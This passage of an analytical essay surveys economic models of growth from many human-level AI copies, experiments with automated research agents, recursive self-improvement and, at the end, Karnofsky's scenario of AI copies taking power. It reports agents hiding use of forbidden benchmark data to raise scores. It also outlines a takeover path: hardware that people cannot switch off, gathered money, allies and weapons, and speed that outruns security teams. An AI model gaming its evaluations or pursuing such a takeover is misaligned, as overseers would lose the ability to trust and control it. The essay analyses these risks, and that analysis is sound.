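Growth also depends heavily on how long the machines take to produce output equal to their own value. At A = 0.5 this takes two years. If it took one year, growth would be 20 percent with the lower saving rate and 46 percent with the higher one. Chips, power stations and the factories that make them would all have to expand at that pace, so estimates of very fast growth without superintelligence depend largely on how quickly an industrial economy could copy itself.

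A country that has AI but few machines gains much less at first than one with many machines. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, a country with equal amounts of capital and labour only doubles its output by going from no automation to full automation. In a second example, with ten times as much capital as labour, output grows elevenfold. Wages in the second example rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. The fall ends when machines can do about 91 percent of tasks, even though the other 9 percent still need people.

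Korinek and Suh also consider an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. If it accounts for a tenth of production, doubling both capital and labour raises output by 87 percent instead of 100. The shortfall is small at first but compounds, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves. In another version of the model, machines also do the research that improves technology, which can make growth accelerate without limit.

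### Which work has to be automated

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks whether growth would have to wait until AI could do everything. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts, literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows.

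He concludes that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Suppose AI is excellent at accounting but needs a thousand times as much computing power to do a farmer's work. At first it makes sense to leave farming to people. But as computing power grows, the country ends up with far more accounting than it can use, while its food supply stays the same. At some point, the best use of additional computing power is farming, even though AI is very inefficient at it. From then on, output grows at the same rate as computing power, and a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

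Restrepo's main assumption about AI's ability is that enough computing power can make up for any weakness. An AI therapist, for example, may need enormous computing resources to match a human one, but the amount is finite. This assumption is more plausible for existing jobs than for unsolved problems, because people already do those jobs, which proves that the work is possible. Restrepo models AGI but not superintelligence, which he describes as AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human levels.

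His results describe the distant future, and his figures can be used to estimate roughly how distant. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. The world had 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁶ operations per second each, they would equal at most 3.4 million brains. If that capacity grew 3.4-fold each year, the rate Epoch AI expects, it would take six to ten years to match eight billion brains. Comparing chips with brains is a poor way to measure work, but AI labour is probably still small next to the human workforce.

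### Why firms have a best size

All three growth models treat a million workers as a million times as productive as one. In experiments, teams of AI agents have shown much smaller gains. The two are compatible because an economy can divide its workers among separate projects. A model by Imas and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, shows how this works and when AI workers would instead gather in one enormous firm.

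Their simplest example has 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, a writer scores the reverse, and a coordinator scores 1 for both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which is low if either average is low. A firm of only coders has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5.

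People also have a coordination score c, which is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. In a firm of m workers with average coordination c, output per worker is:

competence × e^(φm ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c ÷ (1 + m)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which grows quickly in small firms and then levels off. How fast it grows depends on φ, which Imas and colleagues set at 1.75. The next term is the gain from building on colleagues' work. The final division by 1 + m accounts for workers spreading their attention more thinly in a larger firm. When c is below 1, this last effect eventually outweighs the two gains.

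A coder working alone produces 3.6 units. Each coder produces 5.0 in a firm of six but only 4.8 in a firm of twelve, so twelve coders produce more as two firms of six. If each firm instead has three coders and three writers, output per worker rises to 13.8. Imas and colleagues call this gain from complementary skills "mosaic intelligence". Because of it, a team of people can outperform an AI that is better than each of them on average. Identical copies of one model have the same skills, so they can't produce this gain among themselves.

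Output per worker is highest when the firm has this many workers:

φ ÷ (1 − c) − 1

Competence does not appear in this formula. If AI copies have the average human coordination score of 0.78, their best firm size is about seven, whether they are mediocre or superhuman at coding and writing. Better coordination raises the best size, slowly at first and then very fast. The last column below gives each worker's output at the best size if competence is 1:

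| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.78 | 7 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |

With a coordination score below 1 and a best firm size of seven copies, an industry grows by adding more small firms. A million copies would form about 143,000 firms of seven, and the last firm would be as productive as the first. The weak results of large teams are therefore a poor argument against fast growth from copying. They matter for products that only a large organisation can make, such as airliners or advanced chips, but the model includes only one good, which a firm of any size can make.

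### Skill and coordination

Imas and colleagues add AI copies to the 14 people and consider four levels of capability. Copies cost the same to run however many a firm uses. Firms can sell in a very large market, where buyers will take any quantity, or in a niche market with limited demand.

| Type of AI | Task skill | Coordination | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best humans at both tasks | At least the human average, but below 1 | AI firms have about seven copies, and all 14 people keep their jobs at lower wages |
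| Supercompetent | Above every human at both tasks | Unchanged | AI firms still have about seven copies, and coordinators earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best humans at both tasks | Above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, while human and mixed firms survive in the niche |
| ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Above every human at both tasks | Above every human and above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and human specialists work only in the niche |

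The middle two cases are the surprising ones. AI that is superhuman at every task leaves firms as small as before, while AI with modest skills concentrates production if it coordinates well enough. Once c exceeds 1, workers gain more from each other's work than they lose by spreading their attention, so a bigger firm always has lower costs. If the market is large enough, one firm takes nearly all of it.

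In this model, a slight improvement in coordination can determine who owns an industry while adding much less to its output. As the coordination score rises from 0.78 to just below 1, output per copy at the best firm size nearly doubles. At a score of 1.05, a firm with a million copies would produce only about four times as much per copy as a firm of seven copies at 0.78. Raising the copies' competence from the human average of 1.69 to above 9 would increase output per copy more than fivefold, without making firms any larger.

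Coordination also affects how quickly people lose their jobs. In one variant, the researchers raise the lowest wage people will accept to equal the cost of running a copy. When AI slowly improves at the tasks, mixed firms replace their specialists a few at a time. When AI improves at coordination, the human-only firms survive until its coordination score reaches about 0.85. They then all fail at once, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. Well above a score of 1, firms start to shrink again because fewer copies can satisfy all the demand.

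Almost none of these numbers are measured. The human coordination scores, the value of φ and the way skills combine are assumptions. Imas and colleagues call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and say their scenarios are not forecasts. Some companies employ hundreds of thousands of people, so a best firm size of six can't be literally right. The assumption that firms can rent any number of copies at a constant price is also doubtful while chips are scarce. The researchers add that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm.

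Only AI's coordination has been measured, even roughly. Putting Ord's estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 into the formula gives AI firms of two to five copies. Imas and colleagues see early signs of the same pattern in business. They cite a study in which startups built around AI employed 25 percent fewer people than others founded at the same time, with about 15 percent lower shares of managers and entry-level workers. This is consistent with AI being skilled but poor at coordinating, although firms would also shrink if AI replaced junior staff.

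### Intelligence saturation

In the models of Hanson, Korinek and Suh, and Restrepo, fast growth requires machines of every kind to multiply along with the AI. Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that intelligence will grow much faster than anything physical. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour. AI may take over the whole intelligence sector, but the economy needs the output of both sectors, just as a meal takes a cook as well as a recipe.

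How much this limits growth depends on how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the sectors are complements, and more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. In a simple case where both sectors have equal weight and physical output stays fixed, an unlimited amount of intelligence would multiply total output by:

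2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The limit is 2 times current output at σ = 0.5, 5 times at 0.7, and 512 times at 0.9. There is no limit when σ is 1 or above. Output therefore saturates whenever the sectors are complements, but the level could be anywhere from modest to enormous. Kording and Marinescu take their value of σ from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing, a different pair of inputs. They acknowledge how much depends on this value, and suggest that economists and AI experts disagree about growth largely because they have different values of σ in mind.

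The limit also assumes that physical output stays fixed. Workers who lose office jobs could move to physical ones, as they do in Kording and Marinescu's full model. They note that 60 percent of American workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. If all of those workers moved to physical work, two and a half times as many people would be doing it. Robots could raise the limit much further, but human-level AI cannot do physical work without them, and they have improved more slowly than software.

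Saturation limits the gains from better minds as well as from more copies. In a car factory, a smarter controller can reduce scrap and keep the line running, but it can't run the machines beyond their mechanical limits. If the economy is already close to saturation, neither a million more engineers nor a superintelligence would add much, so stopping at human-level AI would forgo little.

The evidence that returns to intelligence are already falling is suggestive at best. Kording and Marinescu cite findings that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that, among the very highest earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise. They add that computers contributed only modestly to growth even though their price collapsed. The IQ findings compare people with each other, so they provide little evidence about a mind outside the human range. A mind that designs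 better machines also lets the same number of workers do more physical work, which has been a large part of economic growth since the steam engine.

### Checking the work

Human approval could limit growth even in purely intellectual work, much as code review already slows Anthropic's programmers. If checking a job takes a person 5 percent as long as doing it, they can approve twenty jobs in the time one used to take, so output can rise at most twentyfold, however many AI copies are added. An economy growing at Korinek and Suh's 18 percent a year would reach this limit in about 17 years. If checking took 20 percent as long, the limit would be fivefold, and the economy would reach it in nine years.

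Restrepo's model excludes this problem by assuming that AGI can do every kind of work, including checking. In practice, copies of an AI can check one another's work, but they tend to miss the same mistakes. Someone also has to take responsibility for failures such as a bridge collapse, and a client or court may insist that it be a person.

Greater quality reduces the need for human checking if it makes errors so rare that people need to review only a small sample of the work. It can also make the work harder to check, as with a million-line proof. But most of the reduction in checking doesn't require superhuman ability. Companies already let experienced professionals send out much of their work without anyone repeating it, and equally reliable AI would need about as much checking, provided that people also trusted its aims. The checking bottleneck is therefore most serious for systems that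 are brilliant on average but less reliable than a competent employee, a description that largely fits the AI systems of 2026, whose abilities are uneven.

### Could superintelligence be useless?

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a much stronger conclusion than the other sceptics. They model people and AI systems as agents that spend money on their own products or on each other's. They find that when one group is more powerful than the other, the two groups stop trading, so the powerful group contributes nothing to the weaker one.

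The argument starts with two agents who share a fixed amount of money. Each permanently sets the fraction of its money that it spends on the other's products. Suppose agent A gets *a* units of benefit from each dollar it spends on its own products and *b* units from each dollar it spends on agent B's. If each buys only from the other, A ends up with half the money and a benefit of b ÷ 2. If A buys only from itself while B continues to buy from A, A eventually holds all the money and gets a benefit of *a*. So A trades only if *b* is at least twice *a*, which means it won't buy B's product if that product is only 50 percent better than its own.

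The paper then considers two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. It assumes that every buyer, human or AI, gets more from each dollar spent on an AI seller than on a human one, so the AI agents never buy from the humans. If the humans bought from the AI agents, they would never earn that money back and would eventually run out. In the model, the humans do better by trading only with each other.

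The result holds even if the stronger sellers are only 1 percent better, so the argument applies equally to superintelligence, human-level AI, or two groups of people. It would imply that a country whose producers were slightly better at everything would never trade with its neighbours. But real countries trade because they make different things. A superintelligence that was better at both medicine and furniture could still gain by buying furniture and using its limited computing power for medicine. The model excludes this because it has only one kind of product.

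Prices in the model cannot adjust either, because Cai and colleagues fix the benefit of each dollar in advance. Normally, if humans ran short of money, their goods would become cheaper until the AI agents found them worth buying. Cai and colleagues also count only the average benefit over an endless future, so a cure for cancer has no value in the model if the patient spends everything on it and has no money afterwards. They propose adding different products, a growing money supply and a preference for earlier benefits in future work. The paper's title claims far more than its current model supports.

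A more realistic worry is that AI owners would have little use for human labour. Restrepo expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, but argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before. If they didn't, he reasons, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce as they do now. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, although he expects AI to make such resources more plentiful.

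### Where quality is missing from the models

The models of Hanson, Korinek and Suh, and Restrepo produce growth far above anything in history with AI that does only what people can do. Very fast growth therefore does not logically depend on superintelligence. But the models are no evidence that superintelligence would add little, because none of them has a term for work beyond human ability, such as finding a cure that no number of human researchers would ever find.

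Such a model could represent better AI as higher productivity. If each machine in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy did twice as much work as a person, growth would rise from 18 to 43 percent a year. Halving the cost of every machine would have the same effect. When better AI only means more of the same output, it has the same effect in a growth model as cheaper copies, and a rule against superintelligence would reduce growth no more than a delay in cutting machine costs would.

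The other models come somewhat closer. Imas and colleagues include a term for skill, and in their example superhuman skill raises output per copy more than fivefold. But that figure depends on scores they chose for illustration, and the skills are coding and writing, which people already have. Kording and Marinescu combine number and quality into a single amount of intelligence, so their limit applies to both and doesn't show which would reach it first. Cai and colleagues only rank agents as stronger or weaker.

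To estimate the missing share, a model would need a separate class of tasks that people can't complete however many work on them, and a value for completing those tasks. Economic statistics are of little help because nobody has ever sold such work. Judging by the growth models, the economy would lose little from a human-level ceiling in producing goods and services that people already know how to produce, as long as copies and machines keep getting cheaper. Any large loss would have to come from inventions and discoveries that even a vastly larger research workforce couldn't make.

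## Research done by many copies, including research on AI

How fast a workforce of AI copies makes discoveries depends on how well researchers work in parallel and on how hard new ideas are to find. Economists combine the two in the idea production function:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge and S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The parallel exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates.

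A thousand times as many researchers make knowledge grow 32 times as fast at first if λ is 0.5, and 178 times as fast if it is 0.75. Speed escapes this penalty. When everyone works ten times as fast, the group does ten years' work in one year, and no newcomers duplicate anything. The table compares three ways of getting a thousand times the effort:

| Change | Initial speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Initial speed-up, λ = 0.75 |
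| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times as many researchers | 32 | 178 |
| 100 times as many, each 10 times as fast | 100 | 316 |
| The same number, each 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row is out of reach on present hardware, and all three assume that experiments keep pace.

Progress in every row slows as new ideas become harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With these values, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year raises productivity by 1.25 percent a year, roughly the rate of the past century. If the number of researchers jumped a thousandfold and then stayed constant, progress would be 178 times the normal rate on the first day, 28 times after a year and about three times after ten years. The decade's progress would add up to about 133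 years at the normal rate.

Making the existing researchers a thousand times faster would instead give about 190 years of progress, though they would have worked for 10,000 years by their own clocks. The gain is so small because normal progress relies on a workforce that keeps growing. A lower λ also reduces progress over a decade by less than the first-day figures suggest. If λ is 0.5, β has to be about 1.6 to fit the same history, and a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers still gives about 100 years.

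### A century of progress in a decade

Forethought argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress within ten. It calculates that this would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. An initial 21.5-fold jump would make progress ten times as fast (21.5^0.75 is 10), and 40 percent growth each year would then keep it at that speed. If effort rose gradually instead, it would have to end up higher, because the early years would contribute less. The world has about ten million working researchers, so a 600-fold rise would be equivalent to having six billion.

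*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold, which together would allow 25 times as many copies each year. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches the world's researchers, and other progress slows. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, which would produce about 300 years' worth of progress. The first century of that progress would need far less effort, and some 16,000 times as much would add only two more centuries.

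Most of this argument needs no ability beyond the human range. The estimate counts every gain in efficiency as more copies of the same quality, and λ and β come from the record of human researchers. The hard part is getting AI to do almost all the thinking that research involves. Forethought defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, so its human-level researcher is a strong professional. Once such systems match the world's ten million researchers, more hardware could supply the rest of the growth, even if software never improved. If capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects, a 600-fold increase would take a little over five years.

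The paper adds that developers could use the same gains to run fewer, smarter models, and that this would probably often be the better choice, but it doesn't estimate how much better.

### How experiments limit the speed-up

Research also needs laboratories, patients and time. Forethought therefore treats research effort as a mixture of thinking and physical resources, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 because wages make up about 70 percent of research spending. If the physical resources stayed fixed, thinking would have to grow about 7,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Forethought allows for 10,000-fold growth, which is still a thousandth of its conservative projection.

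The form of this mixture matters more than the weights. It lets thinking replace experiments without limit, so a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its equipment could make up the loss by hiring enough theorists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a less favourable version in a footnote, crediting the economist Phil Trammell. In that version, copies take the easily divided tasks first, and each further tenfold increase in their number adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on these assumptions.

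Forethought's main reply is that progress is an average over many fields. Drug trials and particle physics might advance slowly while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly. Copies could also reanalyse old data, simulate experiments, and plan the remaining ones far more carefully than people have time to. The paper cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and estimates that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and simulation helps much less in fields without such data.

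An average across fields could also hide a disappointing result. A hundred years of progress in mathematics and fifteen in medicine might count as a century in some index, but people who hear "a century of progress" probably think of advances like antibiotics and jet aircraft. The economy-wide figure is also hard to predict from progress in separate fields, because an industry that becomes very productive often shrinks as a share of the economy. A century of progress in a decade seems plausible for research done mainly on computers. For other research, it depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured at anything near this scale.

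### Headcount or rare talent

The idea production function treats researchers as interchangeable, and simultaneous discoveries give this some support. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Without Darwin, for example, biologists could still have learned about natural selection from Alfred Russel Wallace. A field with enough researchers seems to make the discoveries within its reach, whoever the researchers are. But Wallace was not an average naturalist, so a field might still need exceptional researchers even if, as the list suggests, it doesn't depend on any particular one.

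Scientists differ greatly in how much they produce. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/n², so for every hundred authors with one paper there is about one with ten. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. That estimate relies mainly on citations, which probably exaggerate the gap because famous scientists also attract more readers, money and good students.

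This inequality might help copies. The same paper cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that the most able people go into research first, so the average ability of researchers falls as the profession grows. They attribute about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers to this decline. The thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first, so λ might be closer to 1 for copies than for people. But copies share blind spots, and Ord's estimates for teams of agents are no higher than 0.68.

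Studies of migration come closer to an experiment. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014) that American patents rose by 31 percent in the fields of chemists who had fled the Nazis. Borjas and Doran (2012) studied the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1991. American mathematicians working on the same topics published less afterwards, and the newcomers did not greatly increase the total output of American mathematics. A shortage of university posts may explain the difference. AI copies don't need posts, but they would compete for people's attention. Both groups of migrants were highly trained, so neither study isolates the effect of having more researchers.

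How researchers organise themselves matters too. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that small teams more often produced work that displaced earlier ideas, while large teams tended to build on existing ones. This is a reason to be wary of one giant project, but a million copies could just as easily work in 200,000 teams of five.

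In *Genius on Demand* (2025), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb assume that talent matters. In their model, routine workers can only apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty, while geniuses can create new knowledge, which gets harder the further it is from what people already know. When geniuses are scarce, they are most useful at the edges of a field, because routine workers can handle questions that lie between known answers. When AI supplies more genius, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest, and AI may eventually replace routine workers entirely.

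This model assumes that a million more routine workers would create no new knowledge. That is a strong assumption, since competent scientists publish modest new results every day. Under it, the research gains from many copies depend on whether "human-level" AI includes the ability to create knowledge. Copies of a good professional researcher would have some of that ability, and copies of the best expert would be geniuses on demand, even without superhuman skill.

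### AI researchers put to the test

In experiments in 2026, AI agents did some research very well and the rest poorly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

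The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, and abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent used less than half of its model budget. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost all the same failings.

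Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias seems an unlikely explanation for the result, because the agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded to its criticism by adding caveats.

A thousand copies would probably have produced similar papers, though not necessarily useless ones. A developer could give each copy a different hypothesis and forbid it to switch early. The automatic reviews also raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If someone could also use these reviews to identify good papers, they could run many attempts and keep the best. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this would work, because both papers were bad.

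Agents did far better when a computer could score every attempt. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presented agents for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as intended. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

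The nine copies did much better when each began with a different research direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, as one would expect of agents with identical weights. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production-scale model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Some of the agents' success therefore came from fitting methods to particular data and models.

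A second project gave human researchers a larger role. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw its score on several benchmarks before trying again. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one fault, out of seven of the ten.

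The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

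Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat. A fair test of ability would have let the researchers revise their ideas too. But copies offer the ability to make 150 attempts for the price of a few, so the experiment is quite persuasive evidence about the value of having many copies, though much weaker evidence about the quality of their work.

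Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results, which suggests that they needed little guidance once someone had built the benchmarks. But they still needed oversight, because an agent trying to raise its score may find a way to do so without solving the problem. Monitors found cheating, such as hiding the use of forbidden benchmark data, in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. At that rate, a million runs would include 24,000 with cheating.

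These experiments support the growth forecasts only for research whose results can be scored reliably. People still chose the problems and built the tests, and the agents did badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Newer models already exist and may do better at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models.

### Copies that improve AI

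AI research may have more of these convenient scores than most fields, and success there feeds back into the workforce. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, and the savings can go into a more capable model or cheaper copies. Either of these then speeds up the search for further algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and chips. Three quantities multiplied together have to exceed 1:

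- the return to research, which is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort (λ ÷ β in the idea production function)
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more unit of AI capability
- the gain in capability from better algorithms

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This is about three times the economy-wide value of 0.31 implied by Forethought's figures. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to that score.

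With a return of 1, research effort has to triple every time efficiency triples, or progress slows. The seven points of capability gained from each tripling of efficiency must therefore triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a somewhat earlier model made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain were real, it would be only 9 percent per point. Tripling efficiency would then multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3, and the feedback loop would gradually die out without new people and chips.

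Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and a different input reverses the result. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of development. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent estimate. But the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be at most about 4 percent per point. These lower figures fall short of the threshold under both estimates of efficiency growth, but existing data can't show which side of it AI research is on.

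A second way to estimate the effect is to convert model quality into a number of copies. Using older studies, the paper calculates that one point on the index is worth 16 to 35 percent more copies, so a model ten points better would be worth 4.5 to 20 times as many copies of the weaker one. This conversion rate is shaky because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. If it is roughly right, a company would need to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers for the loop to sustain itself. At the higher return to research, a quarter might be enough, but no company publishes the share it spends.

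The figures that AI companies publish suggest that AI's role in their research is growing. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, an early version of its Mythos model chose better than the human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

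These figures all come from companies that have an incentive to impress investors, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

### What could stop the loop

Shortages of computing power could weaken the loop before it takes off. In 2024, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work that never directly became a product. AI copies doing research need chips both to think and to run experiments, so each extra copy leaves less hardware for testing ideas. The shortage would matter little if a company could replace experiments with thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well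 thought can replace experiments.

Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation that use equal amounts of compute. If copies eliminated the compute needed for one, total efficiency would only double, and further gains would have to come from the other. Some parts also have a fixed limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The paper gives these as reasons to expect AI progress to come in spurts.

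Forethought thinks there is a roughly even chance that automated AI research would accelerate through better software alone. Forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 were more doubtful about a fast result. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8 percent. These forecasts predate all the experiments described here.

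Copies could take AI past the human level without any self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought gives an example of a feedback loop that fizzles out, in which the first generation of AI researchers builds a second that performs twice as well, the second achieves only a further 1.5-fold improvement, and the gains keep shrinking. If the first generation already matched a good professional, its successors would probably still surpass that level.

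Two obstacles could prevent this even with unlimited researchers. One is limited training compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that past algorithmic improvements have mainly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms bring no benefit until training runs are large enough to use them, so capability stops rising if runs stop growing. They caution that developers may have found such algorithms because they expected ever larger runs. Researchers who knew that computing power was fixed might find algorithms that suit it.

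The other obstacle is a lack of good data or tests for anything beyond what people can already do. Copies could train systems far past the human level in code and mathematics, but not so easily in scientific taste, strategy or management. The resulting system could be superhuman at designing algorithms but only competent at running a company, and the loop could continue for some time on that narrow skill alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across all valuable work. They add that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would let the gains spread to everything else.

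## Whether a large population of human-level AI is dangerous

Copies that can do research with little supervision can also do things nobody asked them to do. Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity, and his estimate of 300 million copies is part of that argument. Many other warnings about AI assume that the danger begins when a machine thinks much better than people do.

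### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person could do from a computer, including planning, programming and persuasion. Its developer can run enough copies to equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so their number could reach billions. They also work together towards a shared aim of taking power from people. Finally, they secure some hardware that people can't switch off, gather money, human allies and weapons, and take power.

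Karnofsky only assumes at this point that AI would have such an aim, to find out what would follow. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers was a genius. The comparison makes a good case that a catastrophe doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But it takes for granted coordination that is very hard to achieve, since no 300 million people have ever pursued a single aim together.

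Karnofsky's standard for "human-level" also varies. In the original argument, the copies have the skills of unusually well-paid professionals, such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. In a stronger version, which he gave in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, each copy is as capable as the most capable humans (*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris, 2023). A population in which every member is a first-rate hacker and weapons scientist is much more dangerous than a population of competent professionals of the same size.

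### Numbers, speed and joint action

Having many AI copies helps most with hostile tasks that suit repeated attempts. An attacker trying to break into any one of a thousand computer systems needs to succeed only once, and usually knows right away when an attempt has worked.

The faster the copies work, the less time people have to respond. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person, without breaks, does the work of 30 eight-hour days in each calendar day. If a security team needs one day to understand an attack and agree on a response, each attacking copy has had six working weeks to prepare its next move. This advantage would be the same for a thousand copies as for a million.

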